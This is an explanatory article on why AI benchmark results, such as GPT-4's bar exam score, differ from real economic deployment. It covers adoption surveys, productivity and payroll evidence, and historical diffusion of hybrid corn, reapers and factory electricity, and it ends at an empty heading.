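# Measuring the gap between AI capability demonstrations and real economic deployment

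## What separates a capability demonstration from deployment?

The gap between AI capability and economic deployment is the difference between what AI systems can do in a test and what people and firms rely on them to do in paid work. A capability demonstration is evidence that a system can do a task at least sometimes, under conditions the tester chose. Deployment is routine use in real work, where a wrong answer loses somebody money or time, or does more serious harm. Years can pass between the two. Economists have long studied the same delay in older technologies such as electricity and computers, and much of the disagreement about how soon AI will change growth and employment is about how large the gap is and why it persists.

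### The bar exam

A well-known example is the bar exam score of GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply) that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for new lawyers in much of the United States, at 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated GPT-4's score and discussed what it meant for the profession.

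The percentile itself was doubtful. OpenAI gave no source for it, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could get close to it only by using score charts from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than July candidates. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile among July candidates. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays. Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half and got the same score as OpenAI, but found problems in how the graders had marked the essays.

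Even a correct percentile would have been weak evidence that a model could do a lawyer's work. The exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike the work of practising lawyers. Human candidates sit it with their books closed, while a model trained on a huge body of text is, as Martínez points out, in effect sitting it with the books open. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and too little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format.

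*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, calls GPT-4's performance on the bar exam impressive and notes that parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complicated legal situations, which is much closer to what lawyers do. But the written half is also where GPT-4 did worst compared with people who had qualified. At the time of the study, it had passed the exam only once, in an experiment that nobody had repeated.

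The problem with the bar exam result is one of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The term comes from personality testing, where nobody can observe the trait directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks, treating a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. For the bar exam, the phenomenon readers cared about was competence in legal practice. The exam questions were a poor stand-in for that work, even though the score may have fairly recorded how GPT-4 did on them.

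The weakness is common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from articles at leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses newer benchmarks.

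### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from the laboratory to the economy into stages. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation as turning those methods into products and applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption rises. For a sufficiently disruptive technology, diffusion may require firms to reorganise and laws and social norms to change.

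In software, a language model that can write code is an invention, and an editor that gives programmers the model with access to the right files is an innovation. A firm adopts the editor when it buys it, and has deployed it once code from the editor routinely goes into products that customers use. Intensity of use is a separate measure of how much of the firm's programming goes through the editor, and it can stay close to zero long after the purchase.

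Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. In the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan pairs benchmarks with methods, uplift studies (experiments that compare people's work with and without the tool) with products, surveys with early adoption, and economic indicators with the economy's later adaptation. By this scheme, a benchmark result is evidence about methods, and anyone using it to draw a conclusion about employment has to supply the steps in between.

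The stages overlap. Early users show developers what a product lacks, and developers change it, so diffusion leads to further innovation. One can also accept the scheme without accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's large economic effects will take decades. The scheme describes where delays can arise but not how long they last, and a method that improves fast enough might shorten several of them at once.

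### Four gaps that often pass for one

When people say that AI can do more than it is used for, they may mean one of four things: that a system's best attempt beats its typical attempt, that test tasks are easier than real ones, that automating some work is technically possible but not profitable, or that people who have tried a tool hardly use it. These gaps have different causes and need different measurements.

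Testers can get better results from a system than a typical user does because they control how it is run. Much current testing concerns agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent works inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its steps. A tester can improve the scaffold, rewrite the instructions, allow more computing time and try again after a failure. This is legitimate if the test is meant to show whether the system can do the task at all, but a customer who asks an agent to book a flight gets one attempt, with whatever prompt they typed. The prompt can matter even on the bar exam, where Martínez found that GPT-4's multiple-choice results depended significantly on whether the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

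Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to useful agents. To measure it, a tester would keep conditions fixed to those an ordinary user has, run each task many times, and report how often the system succeeds and how much the results vary. Researchers use pass@k to score whether a system succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k to score whether it succeeds every time. Few published benchmarks come close to this level of testing. In a review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

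A system can be perfectly consistent on a test and still fail at work because the test left out something the work involves. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the historical data the model could use evidence that a doctor had already spotted the problem. That evidence isn't available on the ward before the doctor acts, which is the only time a warning is useful.

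Benchmarks tend to measure the work that matters less, because it is easier to score. Sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers. Preparing a court filing involves strategy, about which good lawyers disagree, but automating it would change the profession far more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is growing, even as they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their first trials of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The trials were early and covered only one kind of work, and the researchers plan to repeat them with better models.

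Measuring this gap calls for an uplift study, in which someone builds the application, gives it to professionals in realistic conditions and compares their output with that of colleagues who work without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the model tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. When Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed these studies in 2025, they found real but typically modest benefits, though that finding will become outdated sooner than the method.

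A third possibility is that the system works reliably enough on real tasks, but using it still loses money. Suppose a task accounts for $20,000 of a firm's annual wage bill, and a system accurate enough to take over most of it costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain. The firm would lose money by automating. If a supplier builds the system once and sells it to a hundred such firms, the cost falls to $500 a year each, plus running costs, and automating becomes worthwhile even though the technology is the same.

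*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 23% of the wages American employers paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating at the time with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), an update by several of the same researchers, covers 420 tasks in 263 occupations and includes partial as well as full automation. It finds that about 11% of the pay for such tasks is worth automating when each firm acts alone, mostly through systems that do part of a task and leave the rest to staff. The methods differ, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive. This 11% share rises sharply when firms across the economy share one system, as they do when they rent a general-purpose model.

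Measuring this gap requires cost data that no AI test produces: the wages paid for the task, the accuracy the job demands, the cost of reaching that accuracy, and the number of users who share that cost. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people who know the work to find the required accuracy, and used a language model to break the tasks into parts, which human coders then checked. Estimates like theirs are only as good as those inputs, but they are at least estimates of the gap itself.

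Finally, first use differs from heavy use. Counting users is easy and gives large numbers, but it doesn't show how much they use the technology. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports survey answers from the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of work hours.

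Historical evidence suggests that measures of how intensively a technology is used deserve more attention than counts of adopters. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, and separates when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country then used it. Poor countries gradually caught up on arrival times but fell further behind on intensity of use. In the model fitted to the data, the difference in intensity accounts for the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century. A count of which countries had the telephone would have shown convergence and missed the growing gap in use. Firms may behave differently from countries, but counting the firms that have adopted AI carries the same risk of missing differences in how much they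 use it.

There are several ways to measure intensity, all imperfect. One is to ask workers how many hours they use AI. Another is to ask about tasks. The survey behind Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) shows respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asks which they perform, and which of those AI regularly helps with. A third is to use companies' own logs. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) counts reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer, and reports that users at the 95th percentile consume seven times as many as the median user on the same $20-a-month plan. This count shows how unevenly people use the product, but it is a poor measure of value because long reasoning about a trivial question counts for more than a quick, useful reply.

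Headline figures often combine several of these gaps. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the share of job tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the share that Claude's usage data covers. For computer and mathematical occupations, the shares were 94% and 33%. Anthropic attributes the gap partly to the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a human to check the result, so the difference combines causes ranging from unreliable models to slow-changing habits. The measure itself also accounts for some of the difference. It counts use that assists a person half as much as full automation, so coverage would be only about 50% even if Claude helped with every computing task but a person stayed involved each time. It also excludes work that people do with rival products.

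### Why the measurement matters

Employment forecasts have gone wrong before by assuming that what is possible will happen. Anthropic recalls a prominent attempt to identify jobs that employers could move abroad, which marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable; ten years later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The company's usage-based measure correlates slightly with official American projections to 2034. Each additional ten percentage points of coverage is associated with projected job growth 0.6 points lower. The theoretical measure alone shows no such relationship. This is weak support, because the official projections are also forecasts, and by Anthropic's own account past ones have added little to a simple extrapolation of trends. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) complains that the public tends to take every report of rising benchmark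 scores to mean that agents are about to take everyone's job, while allowing that this may yet happen.

The cause of the gap matters to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, kept hearing at the Davos meeting about a "capability overhang", a mismatch between what AI can do and the shallow way most companies use it. If that is right, latent demand already exists, and training and experience will bring it out. If firms instead hold back because the systems fail too often or cost too much to check, training employees to use them more will not help, and returns depend on better products. OpenAI has an interest in the first explanation because it sells the tools, but that explanation may still be right.

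When safety rules should take effect depends on the kind of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it. If so, regulators can learn more from evidence of use than from benchmark records. That approach works for a hospital tool or a hiring system, but much less well for deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses an agent to look for a way into a bank's network can run it a thousand times and needs it to succeed only once. The best attempt is therefore the one to measure, and a rule introduced only once agents perform reliably would come too late.

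## How far has AI spread through the economy?

In surveys from 2026, the share of organisations that use AI ranges from a quarter to nine tenths. Most of the difference arises because surveyors ask different people, count different things as use, and weight large and small firms differently.

### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau reports the lowest rate and has by far the largest sample. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses and sends the questionnaire to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the newest figures, from a Goldman Sachs note of early December. 25.0% of American establishments use AI, and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The rate is above 60% in computing and publishing.

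Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A plumber who drafted invoices with ChatGPT could fairly answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Plotting the two series as one line would make this change in wording look like a boom in AI use. Use has grown since then, however. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the Census data under the new wording and shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

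The wording changed again on October 19, 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces this change to an executive order. The Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that the term used to be artificial intelligence, and gives new examples such as generative tools for marketing and coding. The 25.0% figure probably comes from this version. It is close enough to 24.6% that the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

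Firms used to overestimate how fast they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. They now underestimate it. The December rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

### Why the rates disagree

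*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which goes to executives, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

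Weighting explains part of this. The Census rate counts a two-person bakery and a national bank equally, so it mostly describes small firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of American firms but have only 27% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more are under 1% of firms and have 56% of the jobs. Large firms also use AI more. By October 2026, the Census rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine, in Willison's calculation.

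Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit counted are the largest source of variation. But weighting by employment does not close the gap on its own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers this way, and the rate rises only from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the other employment-weighted figure from about the same time.

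Differences between the surveys' questions explain some of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, machine-learning data processing and text generation, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them. Census asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, in a survey whose designers originally wanted to catch only substantial use. The respondents also differ. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Only about 1,000 executives answered the Atlanta Fed's survey, and about one in ten of the businesses that Census contacts reply, so the firms in either sample could differ from those that didn't respond.

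Payment records don't rely on people's memory, but they have other limitations. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data cover customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who are not a random sample of American firms. Payment records also miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

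The share of workers who use AI depends on how often they must use it to be counted. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that in August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. These results come from a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling. Six months earlier, 13% used AI daily, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, which drew on 23,717 responses.

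The highest rate comes from the consultancy McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the respondents who use AI in their own work, more than four in ten were top executives. A large company is also more likely to count as using AI, because it has more departments and only one needs to use it regularly.

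| Source | Who or what is in the rate | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, from Census data | US establishments, late 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 32% |
| Allen, from Atlanta Fed data | US firms weighted by employment, November 2025 | Any of seven technologies | 78% |
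| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | At least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | Daily | 16% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Survey respondents worldwide, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

### From users to hours

None of these rates measures how much work people do with AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used the Real-Time Population Survey since August 2024 to track both how many people use generative AI and how much of their work involves it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which reported their first results, found that 39% of American adults under 65 used the technology and estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. They now put adult use in August 2024 at 45%.

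The newest figures from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* are for August 2026, when 60.8% of adults used generative AI, 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, and workers used it during 5.3% of all work hours. All three are lower than in May, when the figures were 62%, 45% and 6.3%. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall of more than four points in the share using AI at work, but a change in who signs up for the online panel might. This is only one wave, and the next will show whether growth has really stalled.

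*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates the share of all work hours that AI saves. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used AI for work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Respondents choose from brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four, and people who did not use AI for work that week count as zero. The estimated share rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and was 2.1% in August. The level is uncertain because people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The top bracket also hides how much time the heaviest users save, and the question leaves out improvements in quality and work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

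Workers in most occupations use AI, but there are few tasks for which most workers use it. Task-level results by Bick and colleagues, published by Equitable Growth, show that in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But most of the people who do a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and the share is not above 70% for any task. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference between people doing similar work. Experience with AI seems to explain more, since workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Keen people probably also start earlier, which would produce the same pattern. But the researchers also found that people whose jobs involve tasks well suited to AI use it more outside work, which suggests that people learn to use AI by using it. If so, hours of use can keep rising after the number of users levels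 off.

### What AI could do against what people use it for

To judge how much further AI could spread, researchers estimate what it could do. They usually start from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and rate each task by whether a language model could speed it up. In the best-known scheme, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. An occupation's exposure score combines the ratings of its tasks.

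Anthropic can compare such scores with records of actual use. For its Economic Index, the company uses software to sort conversations with Claude by O*NET task. Its measure of observed exposure, from March 2026, gives credit for tasks that a model could speed up and that people bring to Claude for work. If an occupation has four tasks that each fill a quarter of the week, and a model could speed up all four, theoretical exposure is 100%. If users hand one task over entirely, do a second with Claude's help (which earns half credit) and rarely bring it the other two, observed exposure is 25% plus 12.5%, or 37.5%. Anthropic's 33% for computer and mathematical occupations comes from a similar calculation.

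Bick and colleagues can test theoretical exposure scores against actual use because they ask workers directly. In Equitable Growth's working paper version of their study, the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, depending on the score. One prediction was that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the share that common scores predict.

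Chat logs also did poorly. The researchers compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. If each provider's logs were a fair sample of all AI use, their results should be similar. Part of the problem is that the classifier usually has the conversation but not the user's occupation, so it tends to classify a lawyer's request for help tightening a brief as editing documents. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations ended up in that category, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists the task. Bick and colleagues think chat logs are likely to be an inaccurate proxy for occupations' exposure to AI, and they name Anthropic's March paper among several that use them this way.

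Logs from one company are also biased because customers choose its product for particular uses. If a model is popular with programmers, its logs will overrepresent programming, and they contain nothing about people who use a rival or no AI at all. The logs do record what people did rather than what they remember doing, and they are good for tracking how use of one product changes from month to month. Measuring AI use across the whole economy also requires survey data.

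### Profits, and the 95% claim

Wide use of AI has so far produced uneven financial returns. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, roughly its operating profit. That share was about the same in 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling the technology rose from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its value significant. But 80% of respondents who use AI in their work said it had made them more productive. Either the time they save does not show up in earnings, or they overestimate it. The 37% figure is also based on respondents' judgement, because companies' accounts do not list profit from AI separately.

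In August 2025, a much bleaker claim spread, that 95% of company AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's NANDA project based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of some 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four reached production, so the failure rate on the report's own figures is 75%. General-purpose chatbots fared far better, with about 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% putting them to use.

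A tool counted as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that worked but whose savings nobody had tracked could count as a failure. The sample was small and far from random, and if the percentages are based on the interviews, 5% is two or three organisations. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of system the report recommends as a remedy. The study is reasonable evidence that few companies could point to a measured return from bespoke AI in the first half of 2025, but poor evidence of how often pilots fail. The products it covered are also now more than a year old.

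### Payrolls

Most employers report that AI has had no effect on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had changed their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Such forecasts have been too high before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

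In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' answers about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on a manager's impression. Their study covers 25,000 employees and 7,000 firms in 2023 and 2024 and found no significant effect on either pay or hours, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). A strength of the study is that the researchers knew who used the tools and did not have to infer it from job titles. But the data predate the wide use of agents, and an average effect near zero can hide losses in one group.

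American payroll data suggest there may be such a group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment by age and AI exposure with ADP Research, part of a large payroll company. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from the lab that found employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level. This need not contradict the Danish result, because an employer can stop hiring junior workers without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

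The cause is harder to establish than the shortfall. Payroll records list each worker's job and age but not whether they used AI, so the researchers have to assign exposure by occupation. Anything else that hurt young workers in the same occupations, such as technology firms cutting back after their pandemic hiring, would look like an effect of AI. Bick and colleagues' criticism of chat-log exposure measures extends to work led by Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford lab's director.

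Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI are even weaker evidence. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such layoffs in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The drop reflects a change in the reasons companies gave, not a decline in AI's ability to replace workers. The counts also leave out jobs that companies left unfilled without announcing it.

### National productivity

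Firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but its effects are not clear in aggregate data, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

Productivity gains from AI would be hard to detect even if they existed. Suppose workers turned every hour they report saving into extra output. Reported savings rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of work hours in a year and a half, so AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would be a large gain over a decade, but quarterly estimates swing by more than that for unrelated reasons, statisticians later revise them, and there is no way to observe the same economy without AI for comparison.

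The AI boom also makes the figures harder to interpret. Goldman's economists put American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, and spending on that scale changes output and hours whether or not anyone uses the finished data centres well. The productivity J-curve may bias the figures in the other direction, because firms' early spending on reorganisation counts as a cost before the benefits arrive.

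Comparing industries gives slightly better evidence of how far AI has spread. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy American industries while their payrolls shrink. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would cutting staff while sales hold up, even if AI did none of the work of the people who left.

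## Why do useful technologies take years to spread?

Even profitable technologies usually spread slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Some economists attribute these delays to firms that would gain from a technology but know too little about it or would first have to reorganise around it. Others argue that most firms would not gain yet, because the technology is still crude or the old method is still cheap.

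### Hybrid corn

The economic study of diffusion began with corn seed. Hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, started to replace ordinary seed on American farms in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the yearly share of corn acreage planted with it in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted an S-shaped curve called the logistic to each area:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

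Here P(t) is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the speed, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The share grows at a rate of bP(1 − P/K), so growth is slow while few farmers plant the seed, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow again near the top. Because a logistic curve never reaches zero, Griliches defined an area's start date as the time when its share reached 10% of the ceiling. This is t = (−2.2 − a)/b, with t counted in years from 1940.

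Iowa started in about 1936, with a speed (b) of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. Georgia started in about 1948, with a speed of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years, which is a little over four years for Iowa and nearly nine for Georgia. The fit was close. Iowa's start date and speed imply that a is about 2.2, so the formula gives 90% for 1940, which matches the share of corn acreage that Iowa's farmers planted with hybrids that year.

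Griliches traced all three numbers to profit. The start date depended on the seed companies. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and companies went first to areas where corn grew most densely and seed was cheapest to sell. The commercial business therefore grew first in the Corn Belt, although a researcher in Connecticut had solved the main problem of seed production in 1918. Southern farmers started later because good hybrids did not reach them until the mid-1940s.

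Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. Hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, so a farm that grew 50 bushels an acre could gain up to 10, while a farm that grew 20 could gain up to 4. Differences in yield before hybrids and in corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Profit also affected how much land farmers eventually planted with hybrids. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrids levelled off at 30% to 60% of corn acreage in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, because they were profitable there only on the better or irrigated land.

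Iowa farmers took several years to switch to hybrid seed, which is puzzling if it was profitable on nearly every farm there. Griliches thought that they doubted the new seed and needed time to convince themselves. Almost no farmer planted a whole corn crop with it on the first try. But the formula for the adoption curve doesn't account for doubt or learning. Griliches later called time in the curve "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises as the years pass and nothing in the model explains why.

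### Learning about a technology, or waiting for it to pay

As David (2003) recounts in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, Edwin Mansfield, an economist who studied industrial machinery, assumed in 1961 that knowledge of an innovation spreads like an infection, through chance meetings between users and non-users. If a share P of firms has adopted the technology, the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed fraction of those meetings produces a new adopter, adoption over time follows a logistic curve exactly. In this model, the technology is profitable for every firm from the first day, and firms delay adopting it only because they don't know about it.

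Paul David, an economic historian, had doubts about this explanation when he studied the mechanical reaper, a machine for harvesting grain, in the Midwest before the Civil War. He used a threshold model instead, in which everyone knows about the technology but each farm or firm adopts it only once its gain exceeds its cost. Suppose a reaper costs $30 a year to own and saves 60 cents of labour per acre. It pays for itself on farms with more than 50 acres of grain. If wages rise until the reaper saves $1 an acre, the threshold falls to 30 acres. In David's account, the farmers with the most grain bought reapers first, and smaller farms followed as the machine became cheaper relative to labour and its maker, McCormick, improved the design.

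A threshold model can also produce an S-shaped curve. If a few farms are very large, a few are very small and most lie in between, a steadily falling size threshold brings in the few largest farms first, then most of the others, and finally the smallest. The shape of a diffusion curve is therefore not evidence of its cause. The cause matters for policy because demonstrations and advice speed adoption if ignorance is the obstacle, but are wasted on a farmer who has correctly worked out that the machine would lose money. When OpenAI talks of a "capability overhang", it assumes something close to the infection model.

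Averages can also make adoption look slower than it is. Griliches measured an adoption speed of 0.79 for Illinois as a whole, but seven of the nine Illinois districts in his sample were faster. The districts started at different dates, so combining them stretched out the curve. A national adoption rate that mixes early and late industries will look slow for the same reason.

### The electric factory

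Factory owners knew about electric motors for decades before they benefited much from them. David (1990) made this example famous by comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the engineering history.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

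Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could run while the rest of the plant stood idle. Finally they put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been.

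Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The new layouts were worth far more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates may be generous because they came from owners who had just paid for motors, but even a third of that gain would far exceed the saving on coal.

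Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked. Owners had already paid for their steam-powered plants, so switching made sense only if the savings from an electric plant would cover the cost of a new building. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced generators inside factories. Firms finally built plants around the motor when investment boomed in the 1920s.

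Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by more than 5% a year in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one possible cause, and higher wages were another. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright credit the two together, and national figures can't show how much each contributed.

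Comparisons between factories come closer to isolating the effect of electric motors. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It links delays in adoption to power transmission and financial markets, so adoption depended partly on conditions outside the factory.

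### What has to change around a technology

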